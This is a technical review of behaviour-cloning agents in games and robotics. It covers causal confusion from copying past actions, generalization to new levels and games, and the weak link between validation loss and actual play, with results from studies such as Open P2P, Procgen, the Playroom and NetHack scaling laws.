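Suppose a player is either holding a key or not, and this changes on 5% of frames. A policy that only copies the last action, with 95% confidence, has an average loss of 0.20 nats (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). A coin flip has a loss of 0.69. A policy that ignores the last action, judges from the image alone and is right 90% of the time, with matching confidence, has a loss of 0.33. The copier therefore has the lower loss, although only the image-based policy can respond to the game. If the copier starts with the key up and always takes its most likely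 action, it never presses the key. If it samples its actions, it presses the key after 20 frames on average, at a time unrelated to what is on screen.

About three quarters of the copier's loss comes from the 5% of frames in which the key changes, which are the frames where the player decided something. The loss also depends on the recording rate. This player changes the key once a second and was recorded at 20 frames a second. Recording the same player at 10 frames a second would raise the copier's loss to about 0.33, and recording at 60 would lower it to about 0.08.

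Wen and colleagues tested whether cloned policies copy their previous actions in six simulated robot tasks. They removed velocities from the observations and gave each policy the current and previous joint positions. They then used a separate small network to predict each action from only the previous nine actions. In all six tasks, it predicted the cloned policy's actions more accurately than the expert's. In Hopper, the squared error was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the expert. The more predictable a clone was relative to its expert, the lower its reward tended to be. Some HalfCheetah clones never moved from rest.

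Hiding the past from a policy can also make it perform worse. In five of the six tasks, policies given two time steps did better than policies given one, because a single set of positions doesn't reveal speed. Wen and colleagues instead trained a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features. They penalised the policy for any information this network could recover about the previous action that couldn't be inferred from the next action. In Hopper, this raised the error on held-out demonstrations about tenfold, from 0.0009 to 0.0095, but it also raised the average reward from 293 to 683. Choosing between the two policies by validation error would therefore have meant choosing the one with the lower reward. A fuller version of the method reached an average reward of 1,086, compared with the expert's 1,780. However, Wen and colleagues found no significant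 improvement on tasks with images as input.

Copying also helps less when an agent has to predict further ahead. In the key example, the key's last state is still correct 95% of the time one frame later, 67% of the time ten frames later, and half the time 50 frames later. *BPP* (2026) tested robot policies that use history and found that those trained to predict 50 actions at once relied much less on spurious correlations than those trained to predict ten. The 50-action policies did better even when they carried out only ten actions before predicting again.

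### Cars that never pull away

A policy can get stuck in this way even without any history. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained policies on a single camera image, the car's current speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". In the recordings, a car that is standing still nearly always stays still in the next moment, so a speed of zero strongly predicts that the car won't accelerate. As a result, a car driven by the policy can stop, perhaps at a traffic light, and not set off again, which they call the inertia problem.

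The policies learned from 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving by a scripted expert in one simulated town. An episode counted as an inertia failure if the car stood still and used no throttle for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures grew with the amount of training data. The table compares the policies trained on 10 and 100 hours on roads without other traffic. Timeouts include cars that stopped for good.

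| Test conditions | Success, 10 h | Success, 100 h | Timeouts, 10 h | Timeouts, 100 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 97% | 96% | 1% | 2% |
| New town, familiar weather | 66% | 72% | 13% | 8% |
| New town, new weather | 91% | 55% | 4% | 42% |

More training data made little difference in familiar surroundings, helped slightly in the new town, and greatly worsened performance when the weather was new as well. Codevilla and colleagues blame a lack of variety in the data, since adding hours from the same town increased examples of common behaviour faster than examples of the rare reactions that matter.

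They reduced the problem by making the network also predict the car's speed from the image, which pushes it to use visual cues such as free road ahead. In the new town and weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but some cars still never started moving. Cowling's robot arm behaved similarly when it stayed in its rest pose, but staying still doesn't prove causal confusion.

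### Good metrics and poor play in Pixels2Play

Yue and colleagues at the company Elefant AI encountered copying in the agents they built to play commercial games. The first agent, Pixels2Play, predicted actions 20 times a second and could at first use its own past actions as input. *Pixels to Play* reports that the offline metrics looked good but the agent played poorly until the researchers hid the past actions from it. The paper gives no scores for play, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

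Yue, Salia and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to play*, found that a policy with access to past actions did well on validation data but was "useless in practice", because it copied those actions and largely ignored the screen. Differences between compressed training video and live images also produced agents that had promising metrics but often took no action at all.

Hiding past actions from a policy removes information that can help it decide what to do next. Before a race in Need for Speed, the player can shift into gear at any point in the countdown, and the chance that a player shifts grows as the countdown runs. A policy that can't see its earlier actions can't learn this pattern. It also can't adjust to an unfamiliar mouse sensitivity as people do, by noticing how far the view turned after their last movement. The difficulty is to let a policy use past actions without relying on them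 for everything.

### Open P2P

In January 2026 the same team released Open P2P, with its code and data, and let the agent see its past actions again. The training data are more than 8,300 hours of play by experienced players in over 40 games, including Quake, DOOM, Need for Speed and several games on the Roblox platform. At 20 frames a second, that is around 600 million image-action pairs.

The policy is a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, in four sizes from 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters. It processes tokens, which are small packets of numbers. At each time step:

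1. The network receives one token for the screen image, shrunk to 192 by 192 pixels, one for an optional text instruction, and one that only gives it room for extra computation.
2. It produces a single token that summarises the next action.
3. A smaller network, the action decoder, turns this into up to four keys, two mouse movements and two mouse buttons, choosing them one after another so that each choice can depend on the earlier ones.
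4. The action actually taken enters the network as eight more tokens, which later predictions can use.

During training, the input sequence includes the recorded action, so a mask stops the network from using it to predict that same action.

Yue and colleagues brought past actions back because the agent then behaved more like a person, holding a direction for a while before switching, whereas the version without them acted almost continuously. The training data also include the recordings, described earlier, of people freeing a stuck agent. These are useful because the person does something other than what the agent had just been doing, so copying the past action gives the wrong prediction.

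Causal confusion was pronounced when the team had little data, and also when the main network predicted the keys directly, without an action decoder. Adding the decoder and more data reduced it substantially.

### A toy version of the brake light

To study the effect of network size, Yue and colleagues built a tiny version of the braking problem. The policy decides whether to brake from five inputs: whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake was on in the previous step (the brake light), and three random numbers. The demonstrator brakes exactly when there is an obstacle. Obstacles stay for several steps, so the brake light also predicts braking well.

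They measured how causal a policy is by

c = ln p(brake | obstacle, light off) − ln p(brake | no obstacle, light on)

A policy that brakes with probability 0.9 for the obstacle and 0.1 for the light has c = 2.2. Swapping the two probabilities gives c = −2.2, and a perfect policy has infinite c.

Networks with more layers learned to rely on the obstacle faster. A linear policy made no progress, although a linear rule can solve the task. This is odd, because log loss on a linear policy has no local minimum where training could get stuck. The learning rate or the length of training may explain the failure.

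In the toy problem, unlike in a real game, the causal solution also has the lowest loss. The demonstrator brakes with the light off whenever an obstacle appears, and releases the brake with the light on whenever one disappears. These moments are rare, but the policy can only predict all of them by using the obstacle, so more training and a better network should lead to the causal solution. In Quake, past actions carry information about the player's plans that the images lack, and the policy with the lowest possible loss will use that information.

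### The causality score

No one can write down the true causes of a player's actions in Quake, so Yue and colleagues measured only how much the full-size models' predictions change when the images change and the past actions stay the same.

They take 32 recorded sequences and divide each into 10 equal parts. They replace each image, with probability 0.5, by an image from a different scene in the same game, and leave the recorded actions untouched. At the end of every part, they compare the model's prediction on the original sequence with its prediction on the altered one:

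score(f) = Σ_b Σ_c KL( f(o_bc, a_bc) ‖ f(õ_bc, a_bc) )

Here f is the policy, b runs over the sequences and c over their parts, o are the original images, õ the altered ones and a the actions. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities P and Q by summing P ln(P/Q) over the possible actions, and is zero when they are identical. If a model gives "fire" a probability of 0.9 on the original images and 0.5 on the altered ones, the divergence is 0.37. A model that only copies past actions scores zero because altering the images doesn't change its predictions.

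Yue and colleagues computed the score for each model at the checkpoint with the lowest test loss. The score rose with the size of the model and with the amount of data, except with the smallest dataset, of about 30 million frames. It also rose throughout training, even after the models had begun to overfit. At some points in training, a model with 600 million parameters scored higher when trained on 30 million frames than on 500 million, so they recommend reading the score together with the test loss.

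### Is scale a cure?

On the project's website, Yue and colleagues call scale "a practical, robust solution" to causal confusion in game agents. In the paper, they suggest more cautiously that scaling up models and data may be one approach. The score supports only the weaker claim that larger models with more data are more sensitive to images.

An agent can be sensitive to images and still use them incorrectly. In de Haan and colleagues' altered Pong, the picture included a number showing the previous action. A policy that only read that number would change its predictions whenever a swapped image showed a different one, so it would get a high causality score while copying the last action. Ordinary games have similar cues, such as the flash of a gun that the player has just fired. Even without such cues, movement between two images can reveal the last action, which is how Wen and colleagues'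 robots came to copy theirs. *GABRIL* (2025) takes a different approach to causal confusion by training with records of human gaze, which carry information about which part of the image mattered to the person.

The score also depends on the model's confidence. If a model gives "fire" a probability of 0.9 on the original images and 0.1 on the altered ones, the divergence is 1.76. If those probabilities become 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence rises to 4.50, even though the most likely actions are the same. Networks often become overconfident as they overfit, which could explain at least part of the score's rise late in training. A model may also react to the flicker between scenes, because players never see a sequence in which half the images come from other scenes. Yue and colleagues, who used an earlier form of the test in *Learning to play*, called it "an imperfect estimator".

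The project's history suggests that scale wasn't the only cause. The October 2025 model already had an action decoder, about 400 million parameters and about 7,000 hours of data, yet it worked better with past actions hidden. Open P2P uses past actions even in its 150-million-parameter version, with only slightly more data. Unless the October comparison used much less data than the team had collected, something else in the design probably helped. The larger Open P2P models also have lower test losses, so any advantage they have in play can't be attributed to less confusion alone.

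More data isn't always enough to prevent this. In Park and Levine's robot simulations, a program kept generating new demonstrations, so the policies could not overfit. Giving a policy the previous 24 states as well as the current one lowered both its loss and its action error, but could still make the robot less successful. The reason may be causal confusion, or it may be that a longer input can differ from the training data in more ways. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. In another test, Park and Levine changed only the scale of some inputs, for example by multiplying position coordinates by 10. The policies had the same information and almost the same losses, but their success rates differed substantially.

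These robots did one task at a time, and Codevilla and colleagues' extra hours of data all came from one town. Open P2P's data cover dozens of games, and a misleading cue in one game may be absent from another. The variety of the data could therefore explain Open P2P's progress better than the amount does. But the scaling experiment varied only the amount of data and the size of the model, so it can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of amount.

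In one Quake test, the player must press three red buttons on the walls to leave a maze. Without instructions, the largest model pressed all three in about 20% of attempts. With the text "press the red button", it did so in about 80%, though these figures are rough because each condition had only five attempts. The model could find and press the buttons, but it had not learned to do so reliably without the instruction. People often press the buttons in passing, while turning round, so a policy that copies their path but skips the buttons departs very little from the recordings, and its loss is almost the same as if it had pressed them.

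## How well do cloned agents cope with levels, scenes and games they were not trained on?

Most validation sets come from the same games, levels and recording software as the training data. When one of these differs at test time, the agent can play much worse even though the validation loss stays the same. The difference can be as small as another way of shrinking the image or as large as a new game. Validating on better-chosen recordings can predict some of these failures but not all.

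### The same game through different software

Yue and colleagues found that Open P2P did much better offline than in live play, partly because the live images differed from the training images. The players' recordings went through lossy compression twice, once before upload and again when the team shrank the video for training. During live play, the software shrank each image but didn't compress it.

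To measure the effect, the team recorded a few videos without compression, made copies with different compression settings, and compared the model's action probabilities on the originals and the copies. The scene and the player's action were the same in both, so any difference came from the processing. The difference grew as the compression became coarser, and it was larger when the video stored colour as YUV (one brightness channel and two colour channels) than as RGB. The team's hardware video encoders support only YUV, so the team kept it and used a mixture of fairly light compression settings.

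Image resizing also contributed to the gap. The training code shrank images with a PyTorch function, while the live code used one written in Rust. The results looked the same to a person, but the difference added to the gap until the team made the two functions produce identical images, bit for bit. The team also randomly altered the training images by rotating them up to 3 degrees, shifting them sideways by up to 3% of their width, and changing their colour, noise and sharpness. These alterations narrowed the gap substantially and improved live play, although the team gives no scores for play with and without each fix.

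Ordinary held-out recordings can't reveal this problem, because they go through the same compression and resizing as the training data. A researcher could check for it by calculating the loss on a set of uncompressed recordings twice, once with images processed by the training code and once with images processed by the live code. A higher loss with the live code would be a sign of the problem before the agent had played.

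Mouse sensitivity is harder to check offline. At a high setting, a small mouse movement turns the view a long way, and Yue and colleagues note that the model then has trouble making fine adjustments. They chose camera settings for each game before testing. A recording can't show whether a setting suits the model, because the recorded view follows the player's mouse movements whatever the model predicts.

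### New levels of a familiar game

Procgen is a set of 16 simple two-dimensional games. A program generates each level from a number, so researchers can make as many new levels as they need. *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) used Procgen to compare cloned agents on familiar and new levels.

For each game, a demonstrator learned to play levels 0 to 199 by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). A network then learned to predict the demonstrator's actions from the current image, using a million recorded steps of its play on those levels. Levels 200 to 249 were used to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and levels from 250 upwards were used for the final test. Each score is an average over five seeds, with 100 episodes per seed.

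The clones scored lower on unseen levels in 15 of the 16 games. The exception was Leaper, where they scored 2.78 on seen levels and 2.84 on unseen ones, but the demonstrator averaged only 2.71 in that game.

These scores are easier to interpret next to the score of an agent that presses buttons at random. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured random play in eight of the games. The last column below gives the clone's lead over random play on unseen levels as a share of its lead on seen levels.

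| Game | Demonstrator | Clone, seen levels | Clone, unseen levels | Random play | Share of lead kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 27.69 | 20.91 | 17.69 | 1.67 | 83% |
| Bossfight | 8.10 | 7.16 | 5.87 | 0.09 | 82% |
| CoinRun | 9.64 | 9.48 | 8.26 | 3.28 | 80% |
| Fruitbot | 29.81 | 27.35 | 21.18 | −2.66 | 79% |
| Miner | 12.46 | 12.36 | 7.85 | 1.17 | 60% |
| Bigfish | 14.01 | 10.94 | 4.38 | 0.84 | 35% |
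| Dodgeball | 4.61 | 4.01 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 14% |
| Heist | 7.97 | 7.78 | 2.42 | 3.15 | none |

The shares are approximate, because Keshari used different test levels and evaluation code, but they still change how the results for some games should be read. In Heist, for example, the clone kept 31% of its raw score on unseen levels but scored lower than random play. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) also reports a cloning score below random play in Heist, at 2.1 on held-out levels. Its cloning scores were lower than those of Mediratta and colleagues in all seven games it covers, so the absolute scores depend a good deal on the set-up.

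An agent that keeps repeating a failing route can do worse than random play, which would eventually reach the goal. Keshari suggests this happens to some reinforcement-learning agents that always take their most likely action. In Miner, such agents scored 0.60 on unseen levels, below random play at 1.17, but the same networks scored 5.93 when they sampled their actions. A comparison between seen and unseen levels should therefore use the same rule for choosing actions on both.

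Compounding error alone doesn't explain the drop in Heist. On the familiar levels, the clone's own actions also determined what it saw, yet it nearly matched the demonstrator. On new levels, it must have made more errors or more harmful ones, which could then compound.

Mediratta and colleagues also trained a transformer that received a history of earlier images and actions as well as the current image. In Climber, it did about as well as the simpler clone on seen levels (8.35 against 8.27) but worse on unseen ones (3.49 against 4.91). In Miner, it scored 11.10 on seen levels and 1.53 on unseen ones, barely better than random play. The transformer may do worse on unseen levels partly because it copies past actions, but the two networks also differ in design.

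Held-out recordings could reveal this kind of failure only if they came from new levels and the player was good at those levels. The demonstrator in this experiment learned on the same 200 levels as the clone, so it might play new ones badly. After longer training, Keshari's Heist agents reached 6.94 on their training levels but didn't improve on held-out ones. If the demonstrator made mistakes in the held-out recordings, a clone could get a low loss by predicting them. This is less of a concern with experienced human players.

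Mediratta and colleagues used the policy's score when playing the validation levels, rather than its loss, to decide when to stop training. They measured this score after every epoch and stopped when it had not improved for ten epochs. They introduced this rule because many of the methods they compared overfitted within 10 to 20 epochs.

### More levels or more recordings

Mediratta and colleagues tested whether more data would help. They kept 200 training levels and increased the recordings from one million to ten million steps. Scores rose slightly on both seen and unseen levels, and the gap between them stayed about the same. Then they kept the recordings at one million steps and increased the number of levels from 200 to 100,000. Scores on seen levels changed little, but scores on unseen levels rose significantly.

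This fits Codevilla and colleagues' driving experiment, in which extra hours from a single town didn't help in a new town with new weather.

However, the Procgen experiment varied the demonstrator as well as the number of levels, because the researchers trained a new demonstrator on each set of levels. A demonstrator trained on 100,000 levels can't easily memorise each one, so it may have learned more general behaviour, which would be more useful to copy. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of the cloned agent seeing more levels.

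At the other extreme, agents trained on expert recordings of a single level and tested on that same level did about as well as the demonstrator in most games. An agent can therefore play one level very well without learning anything that would help it on another.

### Altering the recordings

Game developers often change a level after someone has recorded demonstrations on it. *Improving Generalization in Game Agents with Data Augmentation in Imitation Learning* (Yadgaroff, Sestini and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem with agents for automated game testing at Electronic Arts. The researchers used data augmentation, which means they added altered copies of the recordings to the training data. In each copy they changed what the agent observed but kept the player's action, on the assumption that the action was still right after a small change.

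The agent had to cross part of a city, press a button to open a door, and enter the building before the door closed. Its inputs were numbers, such as the direction to the goal, and a coarse three-dimensional map of the objects around it. It received no images. The training data were 78 episodes of human play, or 15,380 moments in total.

The researchers tried 38 combinations of augmentations with six dataset sizes, which gave 228 models, and trained each with ten seeds. They took the 19 models with the highest success rates in the original environment and tested them in four altered ones, with 100 episodes per environment. They scored each model by dividing its success rate by that of a baseline trained without augmentation.

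| Test | What changed | Models that beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Building moved slightly and turned 17 degrees, 6 obstacles | 16 of 19 |
| 2 | Building almost in its old place, 17 obstacles | 5 of 19 |
| 3 | Building moved further and turned 21 degrees, 5 obstacles | 17 of 19 |
| 4 | Building behind the agent's starting point, 5 obstacles | 1 of 19 |

Augmentation helped most when the building moved but stayed in front of the agent. It rarely helped when there were many obstacles or the goal was behind the starting point. Small changes to a recorded moment produce similar moments, in which the same action is likely to be right. They don't produce the turn the agent needs in Test 4, because no player in the recordings made it.

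Yadgaroff and colleagues report average improvements of 20% to 80% in the altered environments, but these averages include only the models that beat the baseline. The 23% improvement reported for Test 4 comes from one model. They also give no absolute success rates, so an 80% improvement could mean a rise from 50% to 90% or from 5% to 9%.

They also compared the augmentations by averaging the relative success of all the tested models that used each one:

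- Scaling, which multiplies the continuous inputs by random factors, averaged 1.27.
- State mixup, which blends each observation with the next one, averaged 1.26.
- Continuous dropout, which sets three continuous inputs to zero, also averaged 1.26.
- Gaussian noise averaged 1.25, and uniform noise 1.02.
- Semantic dropout, which sets 12 of the categorical inputs to zero, averaged 0.50.

The poor result for semantic dropout makes sense if the agent needs the erased parts of the map to avoid obstacles. The ranking of the other augmentations is less certain, because most models used two or three augmentations, so the groups overlap, and results varied widely between models. The tested models also included 20 chosen because they did badly in the original environment, which affects the averages. Augmentation made the dataset four times as large, and every model trained for 300 epochs, so unless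 the batch size also changed, the augmented models trained for about four times as many iterations as the baseline. Some of their advantage could come from this extra training.

Altered copies of held-out recordings would test only the small changes the researchers had thought of. To predict the results of Test 4, they would need recordings of people starting the task with the building behind them. A few dozen episodes might be enough, since the whole training set had only 78. A policy that had never learned to turn round would probably have a high loss at the start of those episodes. The results of Test 2 are harder to predict, because people would rarely walk into the 17 obstacles, just as the expert in Super Mario Bros. never stood right next to one.

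### New objects and new games

Researchers can also test how an agent handles new objects by leaving one out of training. DeepMind did this in the Playroom, a simulated room of toys, by removing all orange ducks from an agent's training data. This tests whether the agent can combine a familiar shape with a familiar colour. The removed episodes could serve as a held-out set, but walking towards the wrong toy takes much the same key presses as walking towards the duck, so the average loss might hide a failure, as with the red buttons in Quake. A researcher would need to separately score the moments when the player chooses a direction or picks something up.

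A new game can change the controls, camera and rules at once. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 40,000 hours of public video from more than 1,000 games. The videos show the player's gamepad with the pressed buttons highlighted, and a separate network read the actions from this display. In tests on six games, this network identified button states with 96% average accuracy.

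The researchers covered the gamepad picture before training the game-playing model, because the model could otherwise have read the player's action from it. Held-out videos show the gamepad too, so the model's loss on them would have been very low, but the picture would be missing in live play. As with Open P2P's compressed video, a useful held-out set has to contain the images that the agent will receive when it plays.

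Magne and colleagues first tested the model on 30 tasks in ten commercial games, without further training. It completed a fair share of them, and its performance did not differ significantly between fixed levels, which it might have seen in training, and levels newly generated for each attempt. But they made only five attempts per task, or 15 per game. If a model succeeds in 8 of 15 attempts, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 27% to 79%, so the test could easily miss a moderate difference.

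NitroGen's abstract reports "up to 52% relative improvement" when the model transfers to unseen games. This figure measures how much earlier training on other games helps an agent that is also trained on recordings of the new one. The researchers removed one game from the large dataset, trained the model on the rest, and then trained it further on recordings of the removed game. They compared it with a model of the same design trained only on those recordings, with the same amount of computation. The figure therefore doesn't measure how well the model plays a game it has had no training on.

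The largest improvement, 52%, was on combat tasks in a 3D action role-playing game, with 30 hours of recordings. With the same amount of data, the improvement was 25% on navigation and 5% on tasks specific to that game. Averaged over different amounts of data, it was 25% in this game and 10% in a second one, a dungeon game seen from above at an angle. Magne and colleagues think the first game gained more because the training videos include more games like it. Action role-playing games make up about 35% of the hours. These figures are relative, so a 52% improvement would raise a success rate of 40% to about 61%, or one of 10% to about 15%.

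A held-out set tests a model on a new game only if the training data contains no recordings of that game, as was the case in this experiment before the further training. The loss on such a set is hard to interpret. The screen may not show which button makes the character dodge, so a model could recognise that it should dodge and still assign a low probability to the right button. A high loss would suggest that the model needs recordings of the game, but it wouldn't show whether earlier training would help the model learn from them. Comparing the model with one trained from scratch, as Magne and colleagues did, answers that question more directly.

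*Game-TARS* (2025) reports tests that are closer to real play, in which a model trained on many games played browser games, the shooter Doom and 3D simulators without any training on them. It outperformed people who were new to the game in two of the browser games. But the researchers paused these games while the model calculated its next action, as Magne and colleagues did, so neither these results nor held-out recordings can show how well either model would play in real time.

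## Do game agents with lower loss play better?

Only a few studies measure both the validation loss of game agents and how well they play, and their results seem to conflict. In DeepMind's Playroom, the agents that were worse at predicting people's actions were better at carrying out instructions. In Atari games and in NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game, agents with a lower loss scored higher. Most of the conflict comes from differences in what the researchers changed between agents.

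### Worse predictions and better play in the Playroom

In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2020) recorded pairs of people in the Playroom's simulated rooms. One person, the setter, received a prompt such as "ask the other player to lift something", looked round the room and typed an instruction or question. The other person, the solver, carried out the instruction or answered the question. The researchers collected 610,608 of these episodes and held out a tenth for validation.

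They then trained several agents on the recordings. They scored the agents as solvers by replaying instructions from held-out episodes and having people watch each attempt and mark it as a success or a failure.

| Agent | What it learned from | Success as solver |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning alone | Predicting recorded actions | 20% |
| With auxiliary losses | Also matching images to instructions and identifying visible objects | 37% |
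| With interaction | Also acting in the room and receiving rewards | 47% |
| With interaction and replay | Also practising on instructions from the recordings | 57% |

Pairs of people succeeded more than 90% of the time. The two agents trained with interaction failed less often than the two trained without it, but they gave lower probabilities to the solver's movements in held-out recordings. Anyone choosing by validation loss would therefore have picked one of the two agents that failed more often.

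The gap between 20% and 57% overstates the effect of interaction, because about 17 of the 37 points came from the auxiliary losses, which don't require the agent to act. A fairer comparison is between the agent with auxiliary losses (37%) and the two that also interacted (47% and 57%), and there lower loss still goes with worse play.

The rewards came from a second network, called a discriminator. It receives a short sequence of images together with the instruction, and estimates the probability D that the sequence comes from a person's recording and not from the agent's own rollout. The agent's reward at each step is

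r = −ln(1 − D)

which is 0.11 when D is 0.1 and 2.30 when D is 0.9. The agent therefore learns to reach situations that look like those of a person following the same instruction. In one episode, the agent put a white robot on the bed as asked, and the discriminator gave high rewards around the moments when it found the robot and put it down. When the researchers changed the colour in the instruction to one that no robot in the room had, the same images earned little reward.

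A policy that copied people perfectly would satisfy both objectives, but every agent makes some errors, and the two objectives penalise them differently. The cloning loss gives every recorded action the same weight, while the discriminator receives only the images that the actions lead to. Turning a fraction of a second earlier than the person did raises the cloning loss but produces images that look just as human. Walking to the wrong toy barely raises the cloning loss, even though the resulting images no longer fit the instruction.

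An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Solvers took about 28 seconds to complete a task, and the agents act 15 times a second, which makes about 420 actions per task. Suppose one of these actions decides which toy the agent walks to. Agent P has an average loss of 0.20 on the other 419 actions and gives the right toy a probability of 0.2. Agent Q has an average loss of 0.21 on the other actions and gives the right toy a probability of 0.6. P has the lower average loss over all 420 actions, 0.203 against 0.211. But if both agents sample their choice and nothing else goes wrong, P succeeds 20% of the time and Q 60%.

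Interaction also trains the agent in situations that its own mistakes create, which cloning never does. But interaction couldn't replace cloning. In a simpler task of putting a named object on the bed, an agent trained with the discriminator and auxiliary losses but without cloning never improved on its random starting point. An agent trained by cloning alone learned to put objects on the bed, but apparently picked them at random. Combining cloning with the discriminator worked much better than either alone.

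### Probe tasks and human raters

Human ratings are expensive, and Abramson and colleagues collected roughly 10,000 rated episodes for each agent, so they also needed a cheaper test to run during training. They wrote six probe tasks with fixed wording. Three were instructions (go to an object, lift it, or put it near another) and three were questions (what colour something is, whether it exists, and how many there are). The game engine checks the results without a person watching.

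The agents trained with interaction did at least as well as all the others on the probe tasks, which matches the human raters' ranking but not the ranking by validation loss. The raters' ranking also held in a live test, where people gave the agents new instructions and could react to what the agents did. The best agent succeeded in 59% of the episodes in this test.

The agreement between the probe scores and the raters' judgements is not quite independent evidence, because the researchers used the probe tasks to choose between two trained seeds of each agent and to decide when to stop training. The raters therefore saw agents already selected for doing well on the probes. But this applied to every version, and the raters judged a much wider range of instructions than the probes covered. The probes also have errors. People didn't get perfect scores on them, partly because their idea of a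 completed task didn't always match the program's definition.

Abramson and colleagues also trained a network to judge success from video. It learned only from human episodes, yet its estimates of how often different agents followed instructions were close to the raters' figures (R² = 0.923, where 1 is a perfect fit). It was much less reliable on single episodes. For the best agent, its accuracy averaged 62% over successes and failures, compared with 50% for guessing. It saves the raters' time but, like the probe tasks, still requires running the agent.

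### A card game at 59% accuracy

In the Aalborg University master's thesis *Learning-Based Decision Making in a Competitive Card Game*, Loós (2026) cloned a bot that plays Scripts of Tribute, a two-player game in which players buy cards to improve their decks. The bot won a 2025 competition and uses Monte Carlo tree search, simulating many possible continuations before each move.

The training, validation and test data came from 6,400 games with 673,619 decisions, and Loós kept all of a game's decisions in the same set. The clone's first choice matched the teacher's in about 59% of validation decisions. Always taking the most common legal action would have matched 44% of them, and choosing at random 29%. Yet the clone won only 6 of its first 50 games against the teacher, or 12% (95% interval 4.5% to 24.3%).

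Loós attributes the gap to compounding error. If the clone matches the teacher on 59% of decisions, it would match the teacher throughout a turn of about nine decisions only 0.9% of the time. This calculation assumes that decisions are independent and counts every difference from the teacher as a mistake, although Loós notes that not every mistake matters strategically. Many differences may be harmless, because the teacher's action was among the clone's top three about 91% of the time, and most decisions were about which card to play from the hand, where two orders can lead to the same result.

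Accuracy and win rate are also on different scales, so 59% and 12% don't contradict each other. A win rate depends on the opponent. In 500-game matches against 11 competition bots, a later version of the clone won between 12.0% and 99.8% of its games, even though its network, and therefore its accuracy, stayed the same.

Comparing versions of the clone is more useful. Loós ran three rounds of DAgger of 500 games each, which added 169,056 decisions labelled by the teacher in positions the clone had reached. The table gives the win rate against the teacher and the average win rate over four opponents (the teacher and three other bots), with 100 games against each.

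| Version | Validation accuracy | Wins against teacher | Average wins, four opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 59.24% | 11% | 30.0% |
| DAgger, round 1 | 59.25% | 9% | 31.0% |
| DAgger, round 2 | 59.58% | 12% | 36.8% |
| DAgger, round 3 | 59.47% | 3% | 27.0% |

Neither measure improved consistently. The clones from rounds 2 and 3 differ by only 0.11 points in accuracy but by almost 10 points in average win rate. Loós notes that most differences between single results are within the noise, but this difference in averages is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real. Loós trained one network per round, so the cause could be the added data or chance variation between training runs.

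Loós thinks accuracy stopped at 59% because the teacher's choices depend on simulated futures that aren't in the clone's input. This explanation is supported by the fact that networks with between 84,000 and 2.3 million parameters all reached about the same accuracy. It would also explain why DAgger didn't help, since DAgger adds new positions but not the results of the teacher's search. The teacher's labels may also have been inconsistent, because it had 30 seconds per turn in the first round and 10 seconds in the others.

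All these versions have nearly the same accuracy, so the thesis can't show whether a large improvement in prediction would lead to better play. Testing that requires agents whose losses differ widely.

### Power laws in Atari and NetHack

In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2024) trained behaviour-cloning agents for eight Atari games and NetHack. The Atari agents imitated networks trained by reinforcement learning, each of which supplied about a billion recorded steps. The NetHack agents imitated AutoAscend, a program with hand-written rules, using recordings of about 55 billion steps. The agents had 1,000 to 5 million parameters in Atari and 200,000 to 200 million in NetHack.

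The researchers fixed a series of computing budgets, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). For the NetHack agents, training costs about

C = 6ND

operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of recorded steps. On a fixed budget, a larger model therefore has to learn from less data. For each budget, they trained models of different sizes, computed the loss on held-out games, and let every model play (100 rollouts in Atari, at least 500 in NetHack). They then took the model with the lowest loss at each budget and fitted two curves:

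L = aC^(−γ) + b

R = 1/(cL^δ + d)

Here L is the validation loss, R is the average score, and the other letters are constants fitted for each game. The loss falls towards a floor b as compute increases, and the score rises towards a ceiling of 1/d as the loss falls.

| Game | γ (loss against computing) | δ (score against loss) | Ceiling on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 0.49 | 2.64 | 630 |
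| NetHack | 0.32 | 1.69 | none found |
| Breakout | 0.31 | 1.81 | 40 |
| Phoenix | 0.26 | 5.15 | 7,500 |
| Name This Game | 0.25 | 2.33 | 9,800 |
| Boxing | 0.24 | 4.27 | 52 |
| Q*bert | 0.20 | 4.20 | 16,000 |
| Battle Zone | 0.17 | 3.38 | 63,000 |
| Space Invaders | 0.10 | 2.61 | none found |

In NetHack, halving the loss multiplies the score by about 3.2. The fitted curve for Breakout gives a score of 14 at a loss of 0.5, 30 at 0.2 and 36 at 0.1, so further reductions add less to the score as the agent approaches the expert. A given reduction in loss can therefore raise the score a lot or hardly at all, depending on the game and on how good the agent already is.

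Tuyls and colleagues call loss and score "highly correlated in all games" based on how well the curves fit, but they give no correlation coefficient. Each curve is also fitted to few points, at most 14 in NetHack, because it includes only one model per compute budget.

Comparisons between models trained with the same compute budget are stronger evidence. The curve of loss against model size was U-shaped, with its lowest point at a medium size, and the curve of score against model size was close to its mirror image. So even within a single budget, models with lower loss generally scored higher.

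The best model size for loss isn't exactly the best size for play, however. With 40 billion recorded steps, the NetHack curves give a best size of 138 million parameters for loss at the matching compute budget, but only 32 million for score. These sizes assume different amounts of compute, and a second fitting method gave similar growth rates for loss and score, so the fitting method may partly explain the discrepancy. In Phoenix, the best size for loss grew steadily with compute, but the best size for play had no statistically significant relationship with it. The Q*bert curve levels off at a loss of −0.117, but cross-entropy over discrete actions can't be negative, so the curve must fail at some larger scale.

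The researchers also tested their curves on new NetHack models, the largest of which used nearly seven times the biggest compute budget in the original fit. The loss was almost exactly as predicted, and the scores were slightly higher than predicted.

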